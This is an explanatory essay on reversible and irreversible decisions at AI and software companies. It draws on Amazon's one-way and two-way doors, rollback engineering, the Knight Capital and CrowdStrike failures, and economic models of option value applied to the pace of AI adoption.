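# Reversible and irreversible decisions at AI companies

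## What are one-way and two-way doors, and where does the distinction come from?

A two-way door is a decision that a company can quickly and easily undo if it proves wrong. A one-way door is a consequential decision that is impossible or very hard to undo. The terms come from Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, and are now the usual way to describe an assumption behind fix-after-launch engineering, the practice of releasing a product early, watching how people use it and repairing its faults afterwards. The practice assumes that a mistake does little harm because it can be undone. This suits software that runs on the maker's own servers, where the maker can replace a faulty version for every user at once. AI companies make both kinds of decision, from changing a chatbot's tone to publishing a model that anyone may copy.

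Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a good example of launching first. Andy Jassy, who succeeded Bezos as chief executive, recalled its beginnings in Amazon's 2026 shareholder letter. EC2, the AWS service that rents out computing power, started with one type of machine in one location, ran only Linux, and had no load balancing, block storage or private networking. AWS added all of these later. Its first database service failed to attract customers, so the team built others. By 2015 AWS was releasing new features almost daily, and customers could use them without installing anything.

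These conditions were forgiving, because a customer who needed load balancing in the early days could wait or buy it elsewhere with little loss. But fixing a product doesn't undo harm it has already done to customers. If the service had destroyed a customer's only copy of some records, releasing a better version the next morning would not have restored them.

### The shareholder letters

Bezos described one-way and two-way doors in Amazon's letter to shareholders for 2015. Amazon (2016) attached the letter to a regulatory filing dated April 5, 2016, and Fortune (2016) carried a Reuters report on it. Amazon had grown from 30,000 employees in 2010 to more than 230,000, and Bezos wanted it to keep inventing as a start-up does. He thought one trap for large organisations was to use the same process for every decision.

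Bezos divided decisions into two types. Type 1 decisions, or one-way doors, are "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible". People who dislike the result cannot go back, so these decisions should be made slowly and methodically, with wide consultation. Type 2 decisions, or two-way doors, can be reversed. People who make a poor one don't have to live with the result for long, so individuals with good judgment or small groups should make these decisions quickly. Bezos considers most decisions to be Type 2.

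Bezos worried that growing organisations put Type 2 decisions through the Type 1 process. The result, he wrote, is slowness, "unthoughtful risk aversion", too few experiments and, in the end, less invention. He explained the habit in a talk to an Air Force audience (transcript in GeekWire, 2018). Senior officers spend most of their time on Type 1 decisions and rightly take them slowly, he said. Junior officers model themselves on their seniors and conclude that all decisions should be made that way, so even trivial matters acquire layers of approval. His remedy was for a senior person to pick one junior, tell her to decide without consulting anybody, and assure her that a wrong answer is fine because the team can back up and try again. He described his own job as the opposite, "chief slowdown officer". When a team had already shown him 18 ways of looking at an irreversible decision, he would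 ask for a nineteenth.

Bezos discussed the opposite error in a footnote to the 2015 letter. He wrote that companies that habitually make Type 1 decisions with the light process "go extinct before they get large". He called this case less interesting and granted that there was "undoubtedly some survivorship bias", the distortion that comes from studying only those that lasted. On his account, an observer of large companies in 2016 would mostly have seen too much caution, because the reckless ones had failed before they grew large.

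The footnote significantly limits the letter's advice, which suits a company that is already large and getting slow. Bezos gave no estimate of how often companies make the opposite error of treating a one-way door as a two-way door. He also assumed that error was fatal to the company that makes it. But a company whose misjudgment harms outsiders instead might survive and grow large, and extinction would then not eliminate the habit.

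A year later, in Amazon's letter for 2016, *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, Bezos asked of reversible decisions, "so what if you're wrong?" He advised making most decisions with about 70% of the information one would like to have, because waiting for 90% is usually too slow. This advice depends on the company being good at noticing and correcting bad decisions. If it is, he argued, errors may do less harm than people expect, while slowness is certain to do harm.

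The 70% is a rule of thumb. Bezos cited no measurement for it, and few people could say what share they have of the information they want. He applied it to "most decisions" without limiting it to Type 2, but the reasoning seems to hold only for Type 2 decisions, because if nobody can correct a decision afterwards, the missing 30% may include something important.

Jassy restated the distinction in Amazon's April 2025 letter. He wrote that a company that makes a wrong decision can go back through a two-way door with "few (if any) ramifications", while going back through a one-way door is "quite difficult (if not impossible)". He wanted employees to feel that they own the two-way decisions, "which are the vast majority". Like Bezos's "most", this is an executive's impression, and neither man gave a count.

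Jassy reported that in the autumn of 2024 he asked staff for examples of needless bureaucracy, received almost 1,000 emails, and the company made over 375 changes in response. Because he had asked for complaints, the emails don't show how much of the needless process applied to reversible decisions, which was Bezos's original worry. They do suggest that Amazon still had too much process after eight years of talking about one-way and two-way doors.

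### How the idea spread

The same idea appears in "Bias for Action," one of the 16 Leadership Principles that Amazon expects its employees to follow: "Many decisions and actions are reversible and do not need extensive study." None of the other 15 principles mentions irreversible decisions, so an employee who read only the list would learn just the half of the idea that recommends speed.

Whole Foods Market, the grocery chain that Amazon bought in 2017, repeats the sentence in *Our Leadership Principles* under the title "Just Get it Done" and adds that it is sometimes better to ask for forgiveness than for permission. This loosens the test, since people can ask forgiveness for irreversible actions too.

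AWS passes the distinction on to its customers as management advice. In *Elements of Amazon’s Day 1 Culture*, Daniel Slater describes building a data centre or a fulfilment centre (a warehouse that packs and ships orders) as a one-way door, because it takes so much capital and planning. His example of a two-way door is an A/B test, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and compares the results. *How Amazon’s “Day 1 Culture” can propel growth for SMBs* offers the idea to small firms, and *High-velocity decision-making* is a teaching session on it for executives and team leads. In 2015, Bezos told managers to recognise which kind of door they faced. An AWS security e-book goes further with the heading "Seek two-way doors", which implies that managers should prefer them.

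The press took the idea up quickly but sometimes overstated it. Within a week of the filing, the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016) quoted the Type 1 passage accurately. A year later, Fortune (2017) ran a piece of career advice based on the letters, with "Any decision can be undone" as its first theme. Bezos had claimed this only of most decisions, and his distinction depends on the exceptions. The article also introduces two-way doors with his sentence about being unable to get back, which describes one-way doors. When Bezos later spoke of applying the distinction at Blue Origin, his rocket company, Fortune (2023) reported the plan as a lesson from his Amazon years.

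These sources show that Amazon teaches the distinction to its employees and customers. It is much less clear how employees sort real decisions. The evidence is largely anecdotal, and much of it is Bezos's recollection of his own conduct, such as the stories about the nineteenth analysis and the team rolling their eyes. Neither he nor Jassy offered a comparison of teams that used the heuristic with teams that did not. Amazon's success cannot make up for the missing comparison, for the reason Bezos gave in his footnote. Other companies may have decided just as quickly and failed, and people don't read their shareholder letters for guidance.

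### Where two doors are too few

Reversibility is a matter of degree. In his 2015 letter, Bezos counts "nearly irreversible" decisions as one-way doors. In a December 2023 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Jeff Bezos*), he allowed that a company might reverse a one-way decision by spending a lot of money and time. His example was Blue Origin's choice of rocket propellants, liquefied natural gas for the booster stage and hydrogen for the upper stage. He compared such technical choices to quick-drying cement. Blue Origin could still change the fuel, he said, but that would be "a very big setback".

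Decisions range from easy to impossible to reverse, and people can disagree about where on that scale a decision becomes a one-way door. In the same conversation, Fridman suggested that the launch of Amazon Prime, the company's membership programme, was probably a one-way door, though he called it unclear. Bezos answered that decisions like that would be very complicated to change, which leaves the question partly open. The threshold must also depend on the company, since a reversal that Amazon would barely notice could put a firm of 20 people out of business.

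A decision can become harder to reverse after it is made. Amazon launched Marketplace, through which other merchants sell on its site, after abandoning two failed attempts called Auctions and zShops. If Marketplace had failed in its first months, Amazon would presumably have abandoned it too. But by 2015 outside merchants accounted for close to half of the units sold on Amazon, and over 70,000 of them had sales above $100,000 a year there. Closing Marketplace then would have hurt many people who had built businesses on it. Its success had made the launch harder to reverse, without anyone deciding that it should. Bezos made a similar point in his Air Force talk, where he remarked that experiments get expensive only when they work, and that the follow-up decisions are the ones that need senior judgment.

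Decisions can also become easier to reverse. Jassy's 2026 letter describes how the team behind Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models, found that it needed a completely different inference engine, the software that runs a model to produce its answers. He estimated that building one would normally take 40 people about a year. Six engineers using an Amazon AI coding tool did it in 76 days. This is Amazon's account of its own product, so the figures call for some caution, but if they are roughly right, a choice that once looked permanent had become fairly easy to redo.

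Another weakness of the heuristic is that its definitions combine consequence and irreversibility, though a decision can have one without the other. Consequence is how much harm or loss follows if the decision is wrong, and irreversibility is how hard the decision is to undo. This gives four possible combinations, which the two chief executives, read literally, sort differently.

| Combination | Everyday example | Class in Amazon's 2015 letter | Class in Amazon's 2025 letter |
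|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, hard to undo | Selling the family home | One-way | One-way |
| Serious, easy to undo | Shutting off the water to a block of flats | Two-way | Neither |
| Minor, hard to undo | Shredding an old bus ticket | Neither | One-way |
| Minor, easy to undo | Moving a chair across the room | Two-way | Two-way |

Neither Bezos's definitions nor Jassy's handle the two middle rows well. Bezos defined Type 1 decisions as consequential and irreversible, and Type 2 decisions simply as reversible. The bus ticket therefore fits neither type, and the water supply is left to one person's quick judgment. Jassy defined a one-way door only as a decision that is hard to reverse, so the bus ticket would get a methodical review, a small example of the waste Bezos complained about. His two-way door must have few ramifications as well as be reversible, so the water supply fits neither of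 his classes.

The water supply is the more important of the two. A caretaker can reopen the valve in a minute, but a resident who depends on a home dialysis machine may be in trouble before then. Easy reversal limits how long a harm continues, but not how severe it is in the meantime, and it doesn't repair damage already done.

Later Amazon definitions tend to obscure the difference between a decision being reversible and its consequences being small. In the 2018 talk, Bezos described a two-way door as one where "the consequence of that misstep is small", and Slater's version has "limited and reversible consequences". Starting from such a definition, people can go from "we can switch it off" to "it cannot do much damage" without the separate evidence that the second claim needs. It would be safer to ask separately how much harm a decision could do before anyone reverses it, and how much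 would remain afterwards.

Bezos made a related assumption when he told the Air Force audience why experiments are worth the risk. "The most I can lose is the cost of the experiment", he said, while the value of an invention has no upper limit. This is a fair description of a failed smart speaker, where the company loses what it spent on development and the public loses nothing. It stops being true when a failed experiment can injure people outside the company, because the budget no longer limits the loss. Most of Amazon's own examples (page layouts, membership schemes, television series) are harmless, and the heuristic developed in that setting. Whether it applies to AI depends on what a company releases and who ends up with it.

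### Four terms for AI releases

An AI model today consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. The weights are the costly part of the model, and they fit in files that anyone with access can copy. Whoever has the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model.

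A hosted model runs on servers its provider controls. People reach it through an app or an API, a programming interface that lets other companies' software send requests and receive answers. Users receive the model's outputs but not its weights. As with the AWS services of 2015, when the provider changes the version on its servers, users get the new one the next time they connect.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Each downloader has a complete working copy, and the developer's later corrections reach that copy only if its holder installs them. "Open source", in its stricter uses, also requires the developer to publish the training code and information about the training data.

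Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. It usually takes far less data and computing power than the original training, so small teams can do it. The provider of a hosted model can use it to fix a fault users have found. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can use it to teach the model a company's house style, or to remove the refusals the developer put in.

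## What has to be true for a launch to be reversible?

A launch is a two-way door only if the company could really go back through it. Suppose an online shop updates its checkout page, and the new version charges some customers twice. To undo this, the shop must be able to change the page that customers are using. Somebody has to notice the double charges before they do too much damage. The old page must still exist and still work with the shop's records. And the shop must be able to give the money back. In general terms, a launch is reversible if it meets four conditions:

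1. The company still controls the thing it released.
2. The company notices the fault in time.
3. The earlier state still exists, and the company can restore it.
4. The company can repair the effects.

A launch that fails any of them is at least partly a one-way door.

### The conditions in ordinary software

The shop has control because the page sits on its own servers. *Engineering Reliable Mobile Applications* (Chen, Patnala and colleagues, 2019), which draws on experience at Google, explains that with a phone app, the user controls whether the software changes. Google cannot return an installed Android or iPhone app to its previous version, so it publishes a corrected one and hopes that people install it. Some users lack the storage or pay for their data, and a broken release may discourage others from updating again. Developers keep some control through feature flags, which turn a single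 function on or off without a new version of the app. Even then, phones collect new settings only when battery and connection allow, so a fix can take several hours to reach most of them.

A fault can be hard to notice because the company's own records may look normal. Chen and colleagues describe servers that return apparently valid answers while users see a blank screen, and a maps app that crashes in a new city before it has contacted the servers. How soon the company must notice a fault depends partly on the other conditions. If the shop deletes old versions of its page after a week, it has a week to notice the double charges.

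Gradual rollout, in which a company gives a new version to a small share of users first, helps engineers notice faults because they can compare those users with everybody else. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic. The error rate for the whole service is 1%, which engineers might mistake for ordinary noise. The fault is obvious when they compare the two versions' error rates.

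The third condition is the reason for versioning, which means numbering and keeping each earlier version. But a copy of the old program is not enough if the data has changed since. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, which applies Amazon's idea of one-way doors to software updates, describes an update that compresses data before saving it. Once the new version has saved anything, the old version can no longer read all the files, and rolling back would break the service.

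A tiny change can cause the trouble. In another of the article's examples, servers signal to each other every five seconds to show they are running, and an engineer raises the interval to ten. During the update, servers with the old setting treat the others as dead and cut the connection. To change a data format safely, AWS first updates every server to read both the old and new formats, then waits, usually for a few days, before any server writes in the new one. Engineers can roll back either step on its own but not both, because the original version cannot read the new format.

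None of these techniques helps much with the fourth condition. Turning off a flag or restoring an old version changes the software, but it doesn't reverse the double charges to customers' bank accounts. The shop can refund the money if its records show whom it overcharged, but it may never learn that a customer's rent payment bounced in the meantime.

### How much harm a delay allows

The first three conditions determine how long a fault lasts. A simple formula turns that time into an amount of harm:

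harm before reversal = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to roll back)

total harm = harm before reversal + residual harm

Residual harm here means only the harm people suffer after the company has withdrawn the product, to avoid counting any harm twice.

Suppose a new version produces 1,000 faulty outcomes an hour. The company takes six hours to notice, two to decide what to do and one to restore the old version. By then, the new version has produced 1,000 × (6 + 2 + 1) = 9,000 faulty outcomes. If the company had released it to 1% of users, it would have produced ten an hour and 90 in total.

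The second figure is a little low, because it assumes that the company notices ten faults an hour as quickly as it notices 1,000. If detection took 24 hours instead of six, the total would be 10 × (24 + 2 + 1) = 270. That is still 3% of 9,000, so the gradual rollout remains far safer.

Engineers already use a similar formula. In *Know thy enemy*, Brown shows Google Cloud customers how to rank the risks to their services. He adds the time to detect a failure to the time to repair it, then multiplies by how often the failure happens and by the share of users it affects. The result is an expected loss in minutes per year. Brown warns against trusting the precision of such numbers, since people usually estimate the inputs from intuition, and he accepts estimates that are within a factor of ten. The 9,000 in the example should also be read as a rough estimate.

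Brown counts the decision as part of the repair, but separating the two is useful because a company can shorten the decision by adopting a rule in advance. Google Cloud describes one such rule at Google, where a team that reasonably suspects an error in its new release rolls back first and investigates afterwards. Nobody treats a request to roll back as an attack on the team. The alternative is to write a correction under pressure, which Google has often seen fail or make things worse. The rule makes sense only where rolling back is easy and safe, so it depends on the third condition.

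### When one event carries most of the harm

The formula works well when each hour of a fault does about as much harm as the next. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a configuration change that disrupted YouTube for 13 minutes. The outage would presumably have been about twice as bad if it had lasted 26 minutes, and about a hundredth as bad if it had reached only 1% of viewers. Google relies on harm scaling this way when it recommends gradual rollout, but acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis does not cover incidents such as data leaks.

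The damage from a leak isn't proportional to the size of a trial, because a leak can expose everything at once. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and has a fault that is usually harmless but exposes the whole customer database once in a million requests. A full launch would probably leak the database within a day or two, while a one-day trial on 1% of the traffic has about a 1% chance of doing so. The trial reduces only the chance of a leak. If one happens during the trial, the entire database is still exposed, and a fast rollback won't undo that.

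The company also learns very little from the trial. About 99 times in 100, the trial ends without incident and the company launches the faulty version to everybody. Watching a small group first works well for finding common faults but usually misses rare, disastrous ones, some of which may be too severe for anyone to learn from afterwards.

Harm can also be large when exposure is small, if the harm builds up over time. The American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in this way on August 1, 2012, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings. Knight had installed new trading code in stages over the preceding days, but a technician missed one of eight servers. The other seven handled the morning's orders correctly. On the eighth, the orders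 triggered an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. The function no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept buying and selling. It turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

The fault was small in its share of the servers and in the number of customer orders involved. But losses averaged about $10 million a minute, and nothing in the system automatically halted trading when the firm's losses or positions grew too large. Knight also had a chance to notice the fault earlier. The SEC found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about a related error before the market opened. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

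### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Many large organisations run CrowdStrike's security software, the Falcon sensor, on their computers. The sensor loads early as Windows starts, to catch malicious programs that launch before anyone logs in. CrowdStrike regularly sends it small files that describe new kinds of attack. At 04:09 UTC on Friday, July 19, 2024, the company released such a file, and Windows machines that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Machines that first connected after the withdrawal were unaffected.

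CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new file that contained a rule about a 21st item of data, when the sensor supplied only 20. When the sensor tried to read the missing item, it read memory beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st item, so the sensor had never tried to read it, and neither CrowdStrike's tests nor more than four months of live use had revealed the fault.

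Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of them ran critical services. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports a study that found at least 759 American hospitals had some digital service interrupted. The researchers counted 1,098 disrupted services and judged that 239 of them dealt directly with patients.

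Withdrawing the faulty file did not fix these machines, because each already had a copy. A machine that stayed online long enough could download the good version by itself, but some crashed again before they could receive it. CrowdStrike could not repair those remotely, so its *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) offered a workaround. As GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google* describes, somebody had to start the machine in safe mode, in which Windows loads only the essentials, and delete the file. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers and experts to help customers restore their services.

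Recovery took much longer than 78 minutes. By July 24, five days after the update, more than 97% of the sensors were online again, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). The share reached about 99% on July 29, which is close to normal because it varies by about 1% from week to week. These figures count only machines, not cancelled flights or delayed treatment.

CrowdStrike noticed the fault, decided to act and rolled back much faster than the company in the nine-hour example, but most of the harm still seems to have been residual harm, which came after the rollback. A faster rollback might have spared some machines but would not have helped those that had already crashed.

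A gradual rollout would have helped more. CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor itself in stages, beginning with its own staff, and allowed customers to stay one or two versions behind. It did not stage the small files, which it designed for speed. Staging them limits the damage from a bad file, but customers at the back of the queue wait longer for protection against a new attack. After the outage, CrowdStrike began staging these files too, pausing to observe each group before releasing to the next, and gave customers more control over when they receive them. If the first group had contained 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would still have needed recovery, some by hand. But a crash is easy to notice, so the other 99% would probably have been safe.

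### Three senses of undoing

CrowdStrike took 78 minutes or ten days to undo its update, depending on which of at least three senses of "undo" you mean.

Undoing the release means the company stops distributing the faulty version and, usually, makes an earlier one current again. CrowdStrike did this in 78 minutes. Undoing access means nobody can still use the copies already in circulation. Machines that could not stay online kept the faulty file until somebody deleted it from each one. Undoing the effects means repairing the harm the fault did to people. A hospital can rebook an appointment it missed during the outage, but if the patient's condition worsened in the meantime, the new appointment may not make up for the delay.

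When a company withdraws software that runs on its own servers, people usually lose access to it at the same time. If an online shop restores its old checkout page, for example, nobody can use the new one any more. The same is true of a hosted AI model, although going back to an earlier model has difficulties of its own. But when a developer stops offering a bad version of a phone app, people who have already installed it may go on using it for years. A company used to running software on its own servers can easily assume that withdrawing a product always ends its use.

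## When is it worth waiting before a decision that cannot be undone?

Bezos advised companies to make irreversible decisions slowly, but he didn't explain how slowly, or when to stop analysing and act. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, at first for decisions about roads and wilderness land. Their rough answer is that waiting is worthwhile if the decision-maker will learn something in the meantime that could change the decision.

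Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open. A company that makes an irreversible launch gives up the chance to decide later with better information. This loss is a drawback of launching, though it doesn't appear in any budget.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has a product ready to launch. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the product is harmless, in which case the launch yields 100, and a 20% chance that it is harmful, in which case the launch loses 300. These figures include the gains and losses of people outside the company. Nobody can undo the launch. On average, launching now is worth:

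0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20

The company could instead wait a year, by which time it will know whether the product is harmful. A launch a year from now counts for 10% less, whether it goes well or badly. If the product turns out to be harmless, the company launches it and gains 90. If not, the company cancels it and loses nothing. Waiting is worth:

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 0 = 72

The company should wait, even though launching now would be profitable on average. If it waits, it can launch the harmless product and cancel the harmful one instead of committing to both.

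This result depends on the launch being irreversible. If the company could withdraw a harmful product after losing only 30, launching now would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 74, slightly more than waiting. That loss includes the harm done before the withdrawal and any harm that remains afterward. If it exceeded 40, waiting would be better.

The result also depends on the company learning something while it waits. If it will know no more in a year than it does today, it will face the same gamble, worth 10% less. Waiting is then worth 18, compared with 20 for launching now.

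| Can the company withdraw the product? | Does waiting reveal the harm? | Launch now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 20 | 72 |
| Yes, after losing 30 | Yes | 74 | 72 |
| No | No | 20 | 18 |
| Yes, after losing 30 | No | 74 | about 67 |

Waiting can be worthwhile even if it reveals only some of the harmful products. Suppose the company spends the year on a test that never rejects a harmless product but catches a harmful one only half the time. If the launch is irreversible, waiting is worth 45, still more than twice the value of launching now. Even a test that catches one harmful product in 20 would just about justify the delay, because the possible loss from a harmful launch is so much larger than the loss from waiting a year.

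### Where the idea comes from

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers land that people can develop but cannot restore. People have a stronger reason to postpone development if they expect to learn more about its consequences in the meantime. Economists call this extra value of waiting quasi-option value. In the example it is 54, which is the value of waiting and learning the truth (72) minus the value of waiting without learning it (18).

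*Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examined plans for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace an uncertain outcome with its average make irreversible decisions too often. This is true even of planners who are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about the average result. In the example, such a planner would treat the launch as a certain gain of 20, see nothing to learn by waiting, and launch at once, missing the 72. Economists call the extra caution that comes from correcting this mistake the irreversibility effect.

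Bernanke (1980) then applied the idea to business investment in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*. He concluded that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when waiting would cost more than the expected value of the information it would gain. In the example, waiting costs 2 (20 minus 18) and the information is worth 54.

In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Dixit and Pindyck developed this into a general theory of how firms invest. A firm with an investment opportunity holds something like a financial option, which is the right but not the obligation to buy something later. Investing uses up the option, so the project should earn enough to cover both its own cost and the value of the lost option.

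Waiting is not always right when a decision is irreversible. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985), written partly to clear up a related confusion, explains that quasi-option value is never negative, but the net benefit of waiting can be. If the chance of harm in the example were 2% instead of 20%, launching now would be worth 92, and waiting to learn the truth would be worth about 88. The information would add 5.4, but the delay would lose 9.2. Fisher and Hanemann quote the 1974 paper's point that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way".

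The irreversibility effect doesn't always hold. The early proofs covered all-or-nothing decisions and cases in which benefits rise in proportion to the size of the project. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied how much of a possibly toxic product people should consume while scientists are still investigating it. They found that the prospect of better science justifies cutting back early only if people's attitudes to risk meet a fairly restrictive condition, though they consider it plausible. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, argues that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised but can fail when people strongly dislike shifting consumption from one period to another.

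### The case for adopting AI slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) applied this reasoning to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. After a disaster, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Their example is schools, where it may be impossible to remove chatbots once pupils use them, even if the chatbots clearly harm learning.

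In the model, a sector should adopt the new technology when:

yearly gain from switching > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being stuck

Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, which tends to weaken the case for waiting. The benefit of switching also grows as the new technology pulls ahead of the old. Sectors should therefore switch one after another, beginning with those in which a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure the technology is safe.

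Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen. They doubled the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, which was about 10%, to include lesser harms. If a disaster is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors that have switched then cannot switch back, and they suffer damage of one to five times their output. In the model, 20 years without a disaster lower the probability from 20% to about 8%, and 40 years lower it to about 3%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

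If the technology grows 1.8 percentage points faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth increases the harm from being unable to abandon it. And when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a delay of a few years loses only a small part of them. This result holds only if the damage is large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

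Private firms adopt too quickly in the model because they bear only part of the damage. Suppose the launch in the earlier example is irreversible and does 300 of harm, but the company pays for only 30 of it. To the company, launching now is worth 74 and waiting is worth 72, just as if the launch were reversible. It would therefore launch, although the launch is worth only 20 to society. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or barring it from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

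Acemoglu and Lensman call their paper a first attempt and acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the values they put into it, so the 40 and 60 years are best read as illustrations. The paper also makes waiting look attractive by assuming that use affects neither how fast the new technology improves nor how fast people learn about its dangers. The assumption about learning is more open to dispute. They defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

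### The case for adopting it sooner

The economist Joshua Gans disputed that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), a reply to an earlier version of their paper. He calls the assumption "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms come to light only when people use the technology. In his two-period model, the more widely people adopt AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second.

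If adoption is reversible, learning by doing is a reason to adopt sooner. Suppose that the product in the example gains 100 or loses 300 in each of two years, and that the chance of harm is 30%. The first year has an expected loss of 20, so a company that considered only that year would not launch. But launching reveals whether the product is harmful. There is a 70% chance that it isn't, in which case the company gains another 90 in the second year (100, less 10% for the delay). If it is harmful, the company withdraws it. The second year is therefore worth 63 on average, and the launch is worth 43 overall.

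If adoption is irreversible, the result depends on how optimistic the planner was initially. Gans calls planners optimistic if they would adopt AI even if they could learn nothing more, and pessimistic if they would not. The table compares first-period adoption with what the same planner would do if learning were impossible.

| How people discover harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
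|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for mild pessimists |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

With the example's figures and a 20% chance of harm, a planner who could learn nothing from the launch would release the product to everyone at once. A planner who could learn by doing would launch to only about 69% of users in the first year, because everyone who adopts a harmful product is stuck with it in the second. With a 26% chance of harm, the planner who could learn nothing would not launch at all. The one who could learn by doing would launch to about 47% of users, accepting some permanent harm to find out whether the product is harmful.

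*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's plain-language summary of the paper, concludes that when people can assess harms only in the real world, the precautionary argument "is turned on its head" and there is no reason to delay. This goes further than the model, in which an optimist facing irreversible adoption should still slow down, even if use is the only way to learn.

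Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mostly about facts. Fisher and Hanemann recognized this in 1985, when other economists made a similar objection to the work on wilderness. They granted that if people can learn about a development only by carrying it out, the case for some development is stronger. For example, an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but scientists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without cutting down the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought that people could usually learn about environmental harms without development, as with the plants. They proposed asking whether development is the only way to get the information and, if so, how much development is necessary.

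Whether testing can reveal an AI system's harms before release probably depends on the harm. Testers can check in advance whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison, but they can't easily check whether ten years of using chatbots will leave pupils worse at writing. Gans thinks lab learning works well for products such as drugs and building materials, which behave much the same in a test as in ordinary use, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. For example, a new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short trial but have much broader effects after its release.

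If some use is necessary, a small amount may be enough. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether to allow an AI system's immediate release or require a trial in a sandbox, a restricted setting for experiments. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. Gans also favours small experiments over a general pause in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in Project Syndicate. His position is closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's than the contrast between "faster" and "slower" suggests.

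Gans's model also depends on the favourable assumptions that harm rises in proportion to adoption and that full adoption in the first period is certain to reveal any harm before the second. But harm doesn't rise in proportion to adoption when a single event causes most of the damage, as in the database leak described earlier. And if a harm takes 20 years to appear, even full adoption may not reveal it in time, and people may keep using the technology, believing it has proved safe.

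### When the information comes too late

The British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

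Gans gives nuclear power as an example of early choices that were hard to reverse. Military needs influenced the choice of reactor designs, and the industry kept developing those designs instead of others that might have been safer or more efficient. He worries that AI developers are also concentrating on a few kinds of system, and that if these prove harmful, the alternatives will be too far behind to replace them. He recommends funding research into several kinds at once, even if one dominates in practice.

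The argument for waiting to launch an AI product assumes that people can learn more before the launch, and the argument for launching early is strongest if they can reverse the launch afterwards. At its worst, Collingridge's dilemma rules out both possibilities, which weakens both arguments. In the example, this happens when the company can't withdraw the product and waiting teaches it nothing. Launching now is then worth 20 and waiting is worth 18, so the real choice is between launching now and never launching. If the chance of harm were above 25%, the company would do better never to launch.

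Collingridge recommended preferring decisions that are easy to correct, to keep options open while knowledge is poor. In his commentary, Gans similarly calls for reforms to institutions and infrastructure that would make AI adoption more reversible. In the example, if greater reversibility reduced the loss from a harmful launch from 300 to 30, the value of launching now would rise from 20 to 74, even though the product would be just as likely to be harmful.

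### Delay can be irreversible too

Waiting can also do permanent harm. If a medical AI system would have caught a patient's cancer this year, releasing it next year may be too late for her. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Irreversibility* (2010) that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time passes. Calling a launch irreversible therefore doesn't settle whether to wait, because the delay is irreversible too.

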